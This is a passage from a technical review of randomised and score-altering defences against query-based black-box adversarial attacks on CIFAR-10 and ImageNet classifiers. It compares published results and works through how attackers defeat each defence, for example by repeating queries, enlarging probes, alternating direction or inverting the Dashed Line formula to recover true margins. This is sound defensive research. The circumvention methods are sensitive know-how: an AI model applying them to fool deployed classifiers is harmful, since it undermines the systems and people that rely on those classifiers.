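An attacker can make the binary search more reliable by sending each query several times and using the majority label. With three copies of each query and 5% of answers flipped, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the share of 18-query searches that contain a mistake falls from 60% to 12%. Voting is less efficient for the direction estimate. Three copies lower the multiplier from 1.23 to 1.03 but triple the number of queries, so the estimate needs 3.09 times as many queries as it would without noise. Sending new probes works better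 than repeating old ones, because averaging over different probes already cancels random errors.

### Noise in the input

The simplest randomised defence adds a small random number to each pixel value before classification and draws new numbers for every query. It needs one line of code and no retraining. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) mainly used normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.6 steps on the 0–255 scale.

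Ordinary images are usually far from the boundary, so the noise rarely changes their labels. On CIFAR-10, it changed the labels of 2.1% of ordinary test images but about a quarter of the queries from four label-only attacks. The next table shows how often these attacks succeeded. Byun and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and a Euclidean distortion of 1 on CIFAR-10, and 20,000 queries and a distortion of 5 on ImageNet. The GeoDA attack treats the boundary as nearly flat.

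| Label-only attack | Dataset | No noise | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 61.3% | 20.0% |
| Sign-OPT | CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 81.9% | 22.7% |
| GeoDA | CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| Sign-OPT | ImageNet | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| GeoDA | ImageNet | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

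Noise of 0.01 lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet. Noise of 0.02 lowered it to 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 73.9% on ImageNet.

Noise weakened score-based attacks about as much. On ImageNet, noise of 0.01 reduced the success rate of SimBA, which tries one small change at a time, from 74.4% to 10.0%. It reduced the rate of Bandit-TD, which estimates the slope of the margin, from 98.4% to 16.4%. The noise did not stop an attack that also used gradients from substitute networks, because it depended less on the system's answers.

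On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues also tested a defence-aware HopSkipJump that sends several copies of each query and takes a majority vote. With a total budget of 10,000 queries, using five copies lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%, and they conclude that the query budget limits this attack. With 200,000 queries, using 20 copies raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%, so voting helps an attacker who can make enough queries.

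Byun and colleagues considered that attackers might also respond with larger probes, but didn't pursue this because larger probes can make the direction estimate less accurate. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue that leaving out larger probes led Byun and colleagues to overestimate the defence. In their analysis of score-based attacks, the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the ratio of the noise size to the probe size. When both sizes were 0.01, NES, an attack that estimates the slope of the margin from random probes, almost never failed on CIFAR-10.

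The same ratio matters for label-only attacks. Let μ be the typical change that a probe makes to each pixel value, and ν the standard deviation of the noise. At a point on a flat boundary, the label depends on the sum of the probe's and the noise's components across the boundary. The probe accounts for a share μ²/(μ² + ν²) of the variance of that sum, and the number of probes needed grows by the inverse of this share:

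1 + (ν/μ)²

When the input noise is as large as the probes, it flips a quarter of the answers, but the attacker needs only twice as many probes. Flipping a quarter of the answers at random would require four times as many. Input noise is less damaging because it mostly flips the answers to probes that barely moved across the boundary, and these contribute little to the estimate.

HopSkipJump is unusually vulnerable to noise because its standard probes are so small. At a distortion of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, they change a typical pixel value by about 0.000006. Noise of 0.01 is 1,700 times larger and multiplies the number of probes needed by almost three million. If the attacker enlarges the probes to 0.01, the same noise only doubles the number needed.

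The formula covers only the direction estimate, and HopSkipJump can evidently make progress with a poor estimate. With noise of 0.001, the multiplier for standard probes would still be about 29,000, but the attack succeeded on 81.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

Qin and colleagues let score-based attackers choose the size of their probes and average up to ten answers per query. They also tried training the network further on noisy pictures (fine-tuning) so that it would tolerate noise of 0.05. The table shows success rates within 10,000 queries. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05, except in SimBA, which had a Euclidean limit instead. Square Attack changes random square patches of the picture.

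| Score-based attack | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, noise 0.02 | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned, noise 0.05 | ImageNet, no noise | ImageNet, noise 0.02 | ImageNet, fine-tuned, noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 95% | 48% | 100% | 76% | 58% |
| Bandit-TD | 97% | 52% | 16% | 98% | 46% | 40% |
| Square Attack | 98% | 88% | 62% | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| SimBA | 96% | 45% | 14% | 72% | 39% | 24% |

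Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.6% without noise, 93.6% with noise of 0.02, and 92.4% for the fine-tuned network with noise of 0.05. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 74.9%, 73.0% and 71.2%. Square Attack still succeeded on most images in every setting, probably because its patches are large compared with the noise. In a separate test with a fixed number of queries, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 88%, but lowered that of NES on ImageNet from 24% to 22% because it left fewer queries for new steps.

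### Noise inside the network

A neural network processes a picture in layers, and the numbers that one layer passes to the next are called features. Random Self-Ensemble adds noise to the input of every convolutional layer, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the first and 0.1 at the others. Parametric Noise Injection learns how much noise to add to each layer and combines this with adversarial training. The later randomised feature defence, from 2024, also adds noise to the features.

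Byun and colleagues compared input noise with the two older defenses, Random Self-Ensemble and Parametric Noise Injection, on CIFAR-10. At 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 23.4% of images against Random Self-Ensemble and 20.6% against Parametric Noise Injection, similar to the 22.7% against input noise of 0.01. Sign-OPT succeeded on 18.7% and 18.1%, compared with 22.8% against input noise. But the older defenses reduced accuracy on unattacked images by six to eight percentage points, to 83.4% and 85.2% respectively, while input noise reduced it by less than one.

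Qin and colleagues tested the same two methods with score-based attacks on a different CIFAR-10 network. Square Attack succeeded on 76% of images against Random Self-Ensemble and 39% against Parametric Noise Injection. Noise alone can't explain the better result, because Parametric Noise Injection also uses adversarial training, which moves the boundary. Zimmer and colleagues' experiment with PopSkipJump, the noise-aware version of HopSkipJump, indicates how much adversarial training may contribute. Under attack, a network with Random Self-Ensemble classified 20% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while one with Parametric Noise Injection classified 98% correctly. A network with adversarial training but no noise classified 83% correctly, though its ordinary accuracy was higher.

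### Noise only near the boundary

An operator can preserve accuracy by adding noise only near the decision boundary, where attack queries cluster. *PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attack queries from ordinary ones with a small second network that takes the classifier's three highest scores as input. If the network flags a query, the system returns either the top label or the runner-up at random.

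A label that is wrong half the time contributes nothing to a direction estimate, so the attacker learns only from probes that the second network misses. On CIFAR-10, that network missed 2.4% of HopSkipJump's queries and 8.8% of the Boundary Attack's. If the missed queries were as informative as the others, the attacker would need about 1,700 (1/0.024²) times as many probes with HopSkipJump and about 130 (1/0.088²) times as many with the Boundary Attack.

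Guo and colleagues tested only label-only attacks, each on 1,000 images. The table shows the median Euclidean distortion after 50,000 queries. The Sign Flip Attack is an evolutionary search that reverses the signs of some of the changes.

| Label-only attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, PredCoin | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, PredCoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.13 | 1.12 | 2.71 | 10.18 |
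| Sign-OPT | 0.10 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 9.20 |
| Sign Flip Attack | 0.13 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 39.05 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 7.21 |

HopSkipJump's distortion on CIFAR-10 was still falling, from 0.56 after 30,000 queries to 0.43 after 50,000. PredCoin lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.2 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 6.3 for ImageNet. PredCoin changes the labels of only half the images that its second network flags, so that network must have flagged at least an eighth of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

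An attacker can also use the coin toss to tell which queries the system has flagged. A flagged picture sent five times gets five identical answers only one time in sixteen. The attacker can therefore find the edge of the flagged region and search along it instead of the classifier's boundary. Guo and colleagues found that five or more copies defeated PredCoin. They point out that the repeated queries are easy to detect and that the resulting pictures fool the system only half the time. But an attacker who can submit such a picture twice has a 75% chance of fooling the system at least once.

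Their remedy replaces the coin toss with a fixed calculation. The system adds up the outputs of the classifier's first layer and changes the label if the last digit of the sum is even. The same picture then always gets the same answer, so sending exact copies no longer helps an attacker, and the defence held up in their tests. An attacker could still send near-copies, because a tiny change to the picture can change the last digit, and the answers to many near-copies would vary much as they did with the coin tosses.

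*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) describes a defense that doesn't use a second network. If the classifier's highest score is below a threshold, the defense adds normally distributed noise to all the scores and returns either the noisy scores or the label with the highest noisy score. Aithal and Li mostly used a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks, with a threshold of 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on ImageNet.

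| Attack | Feedback used | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | Label | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 100% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | – | – | 100% | 0% |
| SimBA | Scores | 97% | 15% | 97% | 2% |
| GenAttack | Scores | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| NES | Scores | – | – | 100% | 8% |

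Accuracy on unattacked images fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet and hardly at all on CIFAR-10 with a good classifier. Score-based attacks that accepted any wrong label did better on ImageNet, where, at the same threshold of 0.3, Square Attack succeeded on 38% of images and SimBA on 96%.

A threshold of 0.3 leaves part of the boundary unprotected. A picture that scores 0.45 for each of two classes is on the boundary but gets no noise. Covering the whole boundary requires a threshold of at least 0.5, and Aithal and Li report that thresholds above 0.6 reduce accuracy on ImageNet by nearly five percentage points.

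Below the threshold, the noise is very strong for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The largest of 1,000 random values with a standard deviation of 0.1 is typically about 0.32, so when the top score is 0.3, an unrelated class ends up with a higher score more often than not. This seriously hinders a targeted attacker, who rarely sees the target label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label may benefit, because they only need to push the picture's highest score below 0.3.

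In their tests of defence-aware attacks, Aithal and Li changed the query budget and the step size, but didn't repeat queries or enlarge the search's model of the noise. Their results therefore don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who expects random answers.

### How PopSkipJump adapts to noise

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built such an attack. PopSkipJump follows the same rounds as HopSkipJump but replaces the binary search and chooses the number of probes from what it has learned about the noise:

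1. The attacker assumes that the probability of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two pictures. The curve has three unknowns: the position of its centre, its steepness, and a rate of random errors that applies everywhere.
2. The attacker starts with all combinations of these values equally likely. Each query goes to the point whose answer should reveal the most about them, and the attacker then updates the probabilities. One wrong answer shifts the estimate a little but never rules out half the line.
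3. About every ten queries, the attacker calculates how many probes the direction estimate would need. The search stops when ten more queries would save no more than ten probes.
4. The attacker sends enough probes to reach the cosine that HopSkipJump would expect from a classifier without noise.

If the answers are consistent, the procedure becomes an ordinary binary search followed by an ordinary batch. Otherwise, the attacker sends more queries where the noise is strong and only a few where it is weak. Majority voting with a fixed number of copies repeats every query the same number of times, however strong the noise is.

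PopSkipJump also uses larger probes, which change a typical pixel value by a hundredth of the current distortion. On CIFAR-10, they are about 1,700 times larger than HopSkipJump's. This difference in probe size probably accounts for much of PopSkipJump's advantage. HopSkipJump with majority votes needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distortion, but the gap narrowed dramatically when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave HopSkipJump the larger probes.

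They first tested the attack on MNIST, replacing a share of the labels with other labels chosen at random. The table gives the median distortion, scaled for image size, and the median number of queries.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three copies | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (12,844 queries) | 0.005 (38,532) | 0.006 (14,270) |
| 5% | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) | 0.006 (17,856) |
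| 10% | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) | 0.006 (17,931) |

The Boundary Attack did far worse than HopSkipJump. With 5% of labels replaced, its median distortion grew 34-fold, and sending three copies of each query didn't help. PopSkipJump kept its distortion almost unchanged by using about a quarter more queries. The formula for the query multiplier gives 1.23 at 5% replacement and 1.56 at 10%, so the increase at 10% was smaller than predicted. One reason is that replacing one wrong label with another doesn't mislead an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

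The next tests, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, used actual defences, including input noise, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's distortion at every noise level was about the same as HopSkipJump's on the undefended network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defences provide almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks.

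That conclusion concerns the final distortion. At high noise levels, one attack could take a million queries, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that this may make it impractical. The ratio formula gives a rough idea of when the cost becomes serious. With probes of a hundredth of the distortion, input noise multiplies the number of probes as follows:

| Current distortion | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.07 |
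|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 17 | 197 |

The noise hinders the attacker more as the attack proceeds, because the probes shrink along with the distortion. Noise of 0.01 is therefore a minor obstacle for an attacker who accepts a distortion of 3, while noise of 0.07 is a major one for an attacker who wants a distortion below 1.

### Why the results disagree

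In 2023, Zimmer and colleagues got a more favourable result for input noise. They ran PopSkipJump on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 20,000 queries and a distortion of 3. Noise of 0.07 raised accuracy under attack by almost 13 percentage points but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 30.

| Input noise | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | about 47% |
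| 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 60% |

A fixed query budget explains some of the difference, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the attack use as many queries as the noise required, but it probably does not explain all of it. At a distortion of 3, noise of 0.07 should multiply the number of probes by only about six, and HopSkipJump usually gets well below that distortion within 1,000 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

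The figure of 47% without a defence is also surprisingly high, because an attack with 20,000 queries should have succeeded on nearly every image. The likely cause is that PopSkipJump returns its best estimate of a point on the boundary, and about half of such points would still have the original label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allow for this by using the network's true scores to move each result to the exact boundary before measuring its distance. Zimmer and colleagues instead count a result that keeps its original label as a failure. A real attacker could avoid many of these failures by moving slightly further from the original image.

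In their ImageNet test, the undefended network still classified 97% of the images correctly under PopSkipJump, with 40,000 queries and a distortion limit of 21. The attack was failing before they added any noise, so this test can't show whether noise helps. On CIFAR-10, random cropping gave no clear benefit. Accuracy under attack was between 33% and 49% for the six crop sizes, and only one size gave higher accuracy than the 47% without a defence. With 100 images, each of these percentages has a standard error of about five points.

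Accuracy under attack has another drawback as a measure of how well noise protects a classifier, because it also counts the mistakes that the noise causes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore prefer to compare distances to the boundary, which they place where the most frequent label over unlimited repeated queries changes.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gave a reason to expect little lasting protection from random preprocessing. Developers want a network to be invariant to the random changes, meaning that the changes don't affect its labels, because this preserves ordinary accuracy. But if the changes never affect a label, they can't mislead an attacker either.

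Their example has one input value and two equally common classes. Values in one class are normally distributed around −1 and values in the other around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier checks whether the value is positive. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1, and the developer then retrains the classifier by moving its threshold from 0 to 1. Finally, the system takes a majority vote over many random numbers. If the random number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

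| System | Ordinary accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column. This measure rises when the defence makes the classifier less accurate, and the gain disappears as retraining and voting restore that accuracy. The last column shows the share of all inputs that the system classifies correctly under attack, and the random number lowers that share.

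Standard attacks that had full access to the network but made no allowance for randomness succeeded on 96% to 100% of images against five published randomised defences, provided they took enough small steps. The random errors averaged out over the steps. This is weaker evidence about label-only attackers, who must use queries to estimate each gradient.

The findings are compatible mainly because Gao and colleagues' proof does not cover the number of queries. Noise can greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs without moving the decision boundary. Byun and colleagues therefore saw attacks fail at 10,000 or 20,000 queries, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw them eventually reach the same distortion. The fine-tuning by Qin and colleagues fits both results. It makes the network more invariant to a given amount of noise, but it also lets the operator use larger noise, which increases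 the number of queries the attacker needs. A system that votes over many noisy copies before answering loses this benefit, because the vote averages out the noise before the attacker sees the answer.

Zimmer and colleagues also combined the noise with their score threshold, adding it only when the highest score was below 0.8. With noise of 0.05, this raised ordinary accuracy from 82% to 94% but lowered accuracy under PopSkipJump from 71% to 59%. Part of that drop may come from larger probes reaching pictures that score above 0.8, for which the system adds no noise.

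## Reshaping the scores, 2022 to 2026

Noise that flips labels near the boundary also gives some honest users wrong labels. An operator can avoid this by keeping every label unchanged and altering only the scores, so that an attacker who follows the scores moves in the wrong direction. Researchers proposed four such defences between 2022 and 2026, all against score-based attacks.

Three of the four alter the logits, the raw outputs from which a network calculates its scores. To get the score of a class, the network raises e to the power of its logit and divides by the sum of these powers over all classes. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores, so a margin measured in logits is zero on the same boundary as a margin measured in scores. If only two classes have appreciable scores, a logit margin of 1 means a top score of 73%, and a margin of 5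 means 99.3%.

### A margin that rises as the true margin falls

Chen, Huang and colleagues proposed the first of these defences, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, in 2022. The system divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ, called the period, and turns the scale around within each interval. If M is the true margin and A is the midpoint of its interval, the linear version of the defence returns

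M_obs = A − α(M − A)

where α is the strength of the reversal. With the standard settings, τ = 6 and α = 1, every margin between 0 and 6 has the midpoint 3, so the formula becomes M_obs = 6 − M.

| True margin | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned margin | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

An attacker who moves the picture towards the boundary sees the returned margin rise from 1 to 5 and rejects every step. An attacker who enters the interval from above gets stuck there. Between 6 and 12 the formula gives 18 − M, so a step from a true margin of 6.1 to 5.9 makes the returned margin fall from 11.9 to 0.1. The attacker accepts that step and then finds almost nothing that looks better. The label stays correct because a positive true margin always gives a positive returned margin.

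The system still has to produce a full set of scores with the chosen margin. It starts from the true logits and adjusts them in 100 small steps to minimise

|margin − M_obs| + 5 × |confidence − calibrated confidence|

where the confidence is the top score. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the pictures to which it gives a confidence of 80%. Chen and colleagues get the calibrated value by dividing all logits by a constant, which they tune on separate pictures. The adjustment raised the time per picture from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

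The next table shows a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy after 2,500 attack queries per picture, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. The SignHunter attack estimates only the sign of the slope for each pixel value.

| Score-based attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Input noise | Linear score reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 87.02% | 91.05% | 94.84% |
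| Square Attack | 0.09% | 67.44% | 49.15% | 80.59% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 66.79% | 47.82% | 76.71% |
| SimBA | 3.95% | 75.85% | 64.34% | 83.36% |
| NES | 12.24% | 81.01% | 68.19% | 85.95% |
| Bandit | 41.03% | 76.25% | 41.65% | 78.36% |

Accuracy under Square Attack was 81.36% after 100 queries, and the next 2,400 queries lowered it by less than one percentage point. Most attacks evidently stopped making progress early. QueryNet, which trains substitute networks on the returned answers, reduced accuracy much further, to 49.63%.

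### Attackers who reverse direction

The linear version has an obvious weakness. An attacker who suspects that the scale is upside down can look for steps that raise the returned margin. Chen and colleagues therefore also designed a sine version, which returns

M_obs = M − ατ sin(π(1 − 2(M − A)/τ))

with α = 0.7. For a period of 6, it gives these values:

| True margin | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
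|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned margin | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with 100 queries per picture. The table shows accuracy under three variants of Square Attack.

| Variant | Undefended | Linear version | Sine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.38% | 81.36% | 78.34% |
| Searches in both directions | 57.09% | 62.91% | 76.69% |
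| Searches in the opposite direction | 94.78% | 57.31% | 76.41% |

The sine version withstood both variants here because neither works along the whole curve. An attacker who always moves down the curve gets stuck in the dip at a true margin of about 4.3, and one who always moves up it gets stuck on a peak. An attacker who alternates can go down into the dip, climb to the peak at about 1.7, and then go down to the boundary. Some climbs lead back towards 6 instead, which wastes queries.

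Fu and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with 2,500 queries, reversing direction after 23 failed steps in a row. With the sine version, accuracy on RegNet-Y, one of their three networks, fell from 61.7% under the standard attack to 41.5% with reversals. With the linear version, it fell from 79.9% to 17.5%. Chen and colleagues' test allowed only 100 queries, enough for at most four such reversals, so it would probably have missed much of this effect.

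Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, describe the same idea as the Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, it raised Square Attack's success rate against the sine version from 45.80% to 81.42%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 on the undefended network.

Chen and colleagues argue that a real attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and would need queries and effort to find out. This is a fair point about attacks built around a particular formula, but an attacker who alternates between two directions only needs to suspect that the scores may be misleading.

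### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that any smooth curve has stretches that an attacker can follow in one direction or the other. Their Dashed Line Defense (2026) breaks the curve into pieces. If B is the lower end of the interval that contains M, and r = M − B, the system returns one of two values:

upper branch: M_obs = B + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower branch: M_obs = B + hτ − hr

They use τ = 6 and h = 0.3, so for a true margin M below 6 the two branches are 1.8 + 0.7M and 1.8 − 0.3M. The system switches between them in strips 0.12 wide, so neighbouring margins can get very different answers.

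| True margin | Branch | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | lower | 0.30 |
| 4.90 | upper | 5.23 |
| 4.75 | lower | 0.38 |

Suppose an attacker reaches a picture whose true margin is 5.00, but the returned margin is 0.30. Every picture closer to the boundary has a higher returned margin, whichever branch it falls on, so a standard attack rejects them all. The attacker can reverse direction, but this helps only until the search lands on the other branch.

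Fu and colleagues prove two results for a version that picks the branch at random, with probability p for the upper one. They assume that the attack starts at a margin of at least τ and that no single step changes the margin by ε or more. A standard attack with unlimited queries then succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For τ = 6 and p = 0.5, the limit is 0.05% if ε = 0.5, but 3% if ε = 1 and 25% if ε = 2. In their experiment with the random version on WideResNet-50, standard Square Attack succeeded on 29.8% of pictures. The assumptions probably fail for many pictures, since some start with a margin below 6 and a large square patch can change the margin a great deal in one step.

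The second theorem shows that attackers who alternate must reverse direction at least 2⌊(τ − 2ε)/ε⌋p(1 − p) times on average, which is five times for ε = 0.5. If each reversal follows 23 failed steps, that wastes 115 queries, a small share of a 2,500-query budget. The evidence that the defence works against these attackers therefore has to come from the experiments.

Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack with four tactics: following the standard rule, reversing direction when stuck, accepting worse pictures half the time, and using simulated annealing, which accepts worse pictures with a probability that falls as the search goes on. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of the four tactics, for 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each undefended network had classified correctly.

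| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| Linear score reversal | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| Sine score reversal | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

The last row comes from simulated annealing, which was a poor attack even without the defence. It left 58.1% of the photographs correctly classified on the undefended WideResNet-50, less than three points below the result with the defence. A better attack on the defence may well exist.

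One follows from the formulas. For true margins below 6, the upper branch produces only values above 1.8 and the lower branch only values below it. An attacker who knows τ and h can tell the branch from the returned value and solve for M. A returned margin of 0.30 comes from the lower branch, so M = (1.8 − 0.30)/0.3 = 5.0. A returned margin of 5.23 comes from the upper branch, so M = (5.23 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9. The same method works for higher intervals because their returned values never overlap. This attacker recovers the true margin from every answer. The four tactics don't include this calculation, so the results apply to attackers who lack the formula or the two settings. An operator can keep the settings secret, but an attacker might estimate them by querying a series of slightly different pictures.

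The sine version of the older defence is harder to undo, because most returned values correspond to three different true margins.

Fu and colleagues advise against using the random version in practice. An attacker can send the same picture until it gets two different margins, and the larger one must belong to the upper branch, which falls steadily towards the boundary. They say this takes an average of five queries per picture when p = 0.5. The correct average is three, because the attacker needs one query for the first answer and an average of two more to get the other.

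### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues rely on randomness after all. For each query, their system multiplies all the logits by the same random number m, drawn evenly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. This raises the ratio between any two scores to the power m:

new ratio = (old ratio)^m

Since m is positive, the classes keep their order. A picture that scores 0.46 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog" is almost on the boundary, and the ratio of its two scores is 1.02. That ratio becomes 1.25 if m = 10 and 9 if m = 100. An attacker who compares the scores of two pictures mostly learns which picture happened to get the larger m.

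With the wide range, Square Attack's success rate within 10,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 100% to 43.05%, and SignHunter's fell from 100% to 17.85%. NES still succeeded on 73.03% of pictures. It averages over many probes at each step, which probably cancels part of the randomness.

An attacker can also send the same picture several times and average the answers. With ten copies of each query, Square Attack succeeded on 42.53% of pictures, up from 36.34% with one copy and the same number of steps. In a separate test with 25 copies, it succeeded on 75.73%, and the successful attacks took 889 queries on average. Using 50 or 100 copies brought no further gain, presumably because the budget then allowed too few steps.

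An attacker may not need averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the system returns the scaled logits, and the factor m cancels when an attacker divides one difference between logits by another. Suppose the three highest logits are 8, 5 and 2. The gap between the first and second is 3, the gap between the first and third is 6, and their ratio is 0.5. If m = 40, the logits become 320, 200 and 80, and the ratio is still 0.5. The ratio reaches zero exactly on the boundary, so an attacker can try to minimise it instead of the margin, with one query per picture and no noise. Their defence-aware tests used only averaging. If the system returns scores instead of logits, a large m pushes all but the top score so close to zero that rounding may erase the ratio.

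In that case, the answer contains little more than the label, as the calibration figures confirm for the wide range. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so a classifier that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate. The CIFAR-10 network in this test was wrong on 4.47% of pictures, and its calibration error with the defence was 4.48%.

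### Gradient Confusion Defense

The three defences so far change the margin without regard to how it depends on the pixels. Javeri and colleagues use the network's internals to choose scores whose slope misleads the attacker. For each query, their system solves

minimise ∇M_obs(x) · ∇M(x)

where ∇M is the direction in pixel space in which the true margin rises fastest, ∇M_obs is the same for the returned margin, and both margins are differences between scores. The product is lowest when the two directions are opposite. The system also has to keep the top class and to change the scores by no more than 0.5 in total.

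The slope of the returned margin depends on the system's outputs for neighbouring pictures, which it has not yet computed. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the altered logits respond to each pixel in the same way as the true ones. They can then calculate a target slope from the network and use a standard optimiser to find scores that come close to it. On ImageNet, the optimiser adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores. If the top class changes, a final correction restores it. The procedure adds about 15% to the time per picture.

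Their two theorems describe a system that returns the true scores with probability p and the altered ones otherwise. The first covers attackers who estimate the slope. If both margins change at a limited rate and stay close to each other in value, then after T steps

average |∇M|² ≤ C/(p√T) − ((1 − p)/p) × average (∇M_obs · ∇M)

where C depends on the network and on p. When the two slopes point in opposite directions, the last term makes the right-hand side larger, and Javeri and colleagues infer that the attacker needs more steps. That doesn't follow, because a higher upper limit doesn't stop an attacker from doing much better than the limit. Fu and colleagues had already made this objection to Qin and colleagues' analysis of input noise.

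The second theorem is of the right kind. When an attacker tries a small random step, the chance of misjudging whether it helps is at least

(1 − p)² × (θ/π − a correction that shrinks with the step size)

where θ is the angle between the two slopes. The actual defence always returns altered scores, so p = 0. For θ = 90°, the attacker would misjudge about half of all small steps.

The measured angles were smaller. For ten ImageNet photographs, the average angle ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°. For ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the overall average stayed between 25° and 28° during most of a 100-step Square Attack. At 26°, the main term of the theorem is 14%, and a small step along the returned slope still makes 90% as much progress as one along the true slope. These effects seem too small to explain how far success rates fell in the experiments, which allowed 1,000 queries and changes of up to 0.05 per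 pixel value.

| Score-based attack on CIFAR-10 | Undefended | Sine score reversal | Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.38% | 43.41% | 47.31% | 30.71% |
| SignHunter | 98.97% | 32.09% | 21.06% | 14.53% |
| Bandit | 98.03% | 38.08% | 25.11% | 28.12% |

Successful Square Attacks on the network with Gradient Confusion took 11 queries on average. They probably succeeded because an early patch happened to work, while the others got stuck at a picture with an unusually low returned margin, as they do with the older defences. Sine score reversal did better than Gradient Confusion on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network of a different type. Square Attack succeeded on 26.74% of pictures against sine score reversal and 33.83% against Gradient Confusion.

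Javeri and colleagues also tried two defence-aware attacks on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten answers gave a success rate of 24.04%, and the Pendulum attack gave 30.12%. Both did worse than the ordinary attack, which succeeded 33.83% of the time, so these results are little guide to what an informed attacker could do. Averaging could not help because this defence always gives the same answer to the same picture, so repeated queries only use up the query budget.

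### Why label-only attacks are unaffected

An attack that uses only labels proceeds the same way with and without a label-preserving score change. The first query depends only on the original picture and the attacker's random choices, so it is the same in both cases and gets the same label. The attacker chooses each later query from the earlier queries, their labels and the random choices, so by induction every query and label is the same. For any sequence of random choices, the attack therefore has the same outcome, number of queries and distortion in both cases, and so the success rates and average query counts are also equal.

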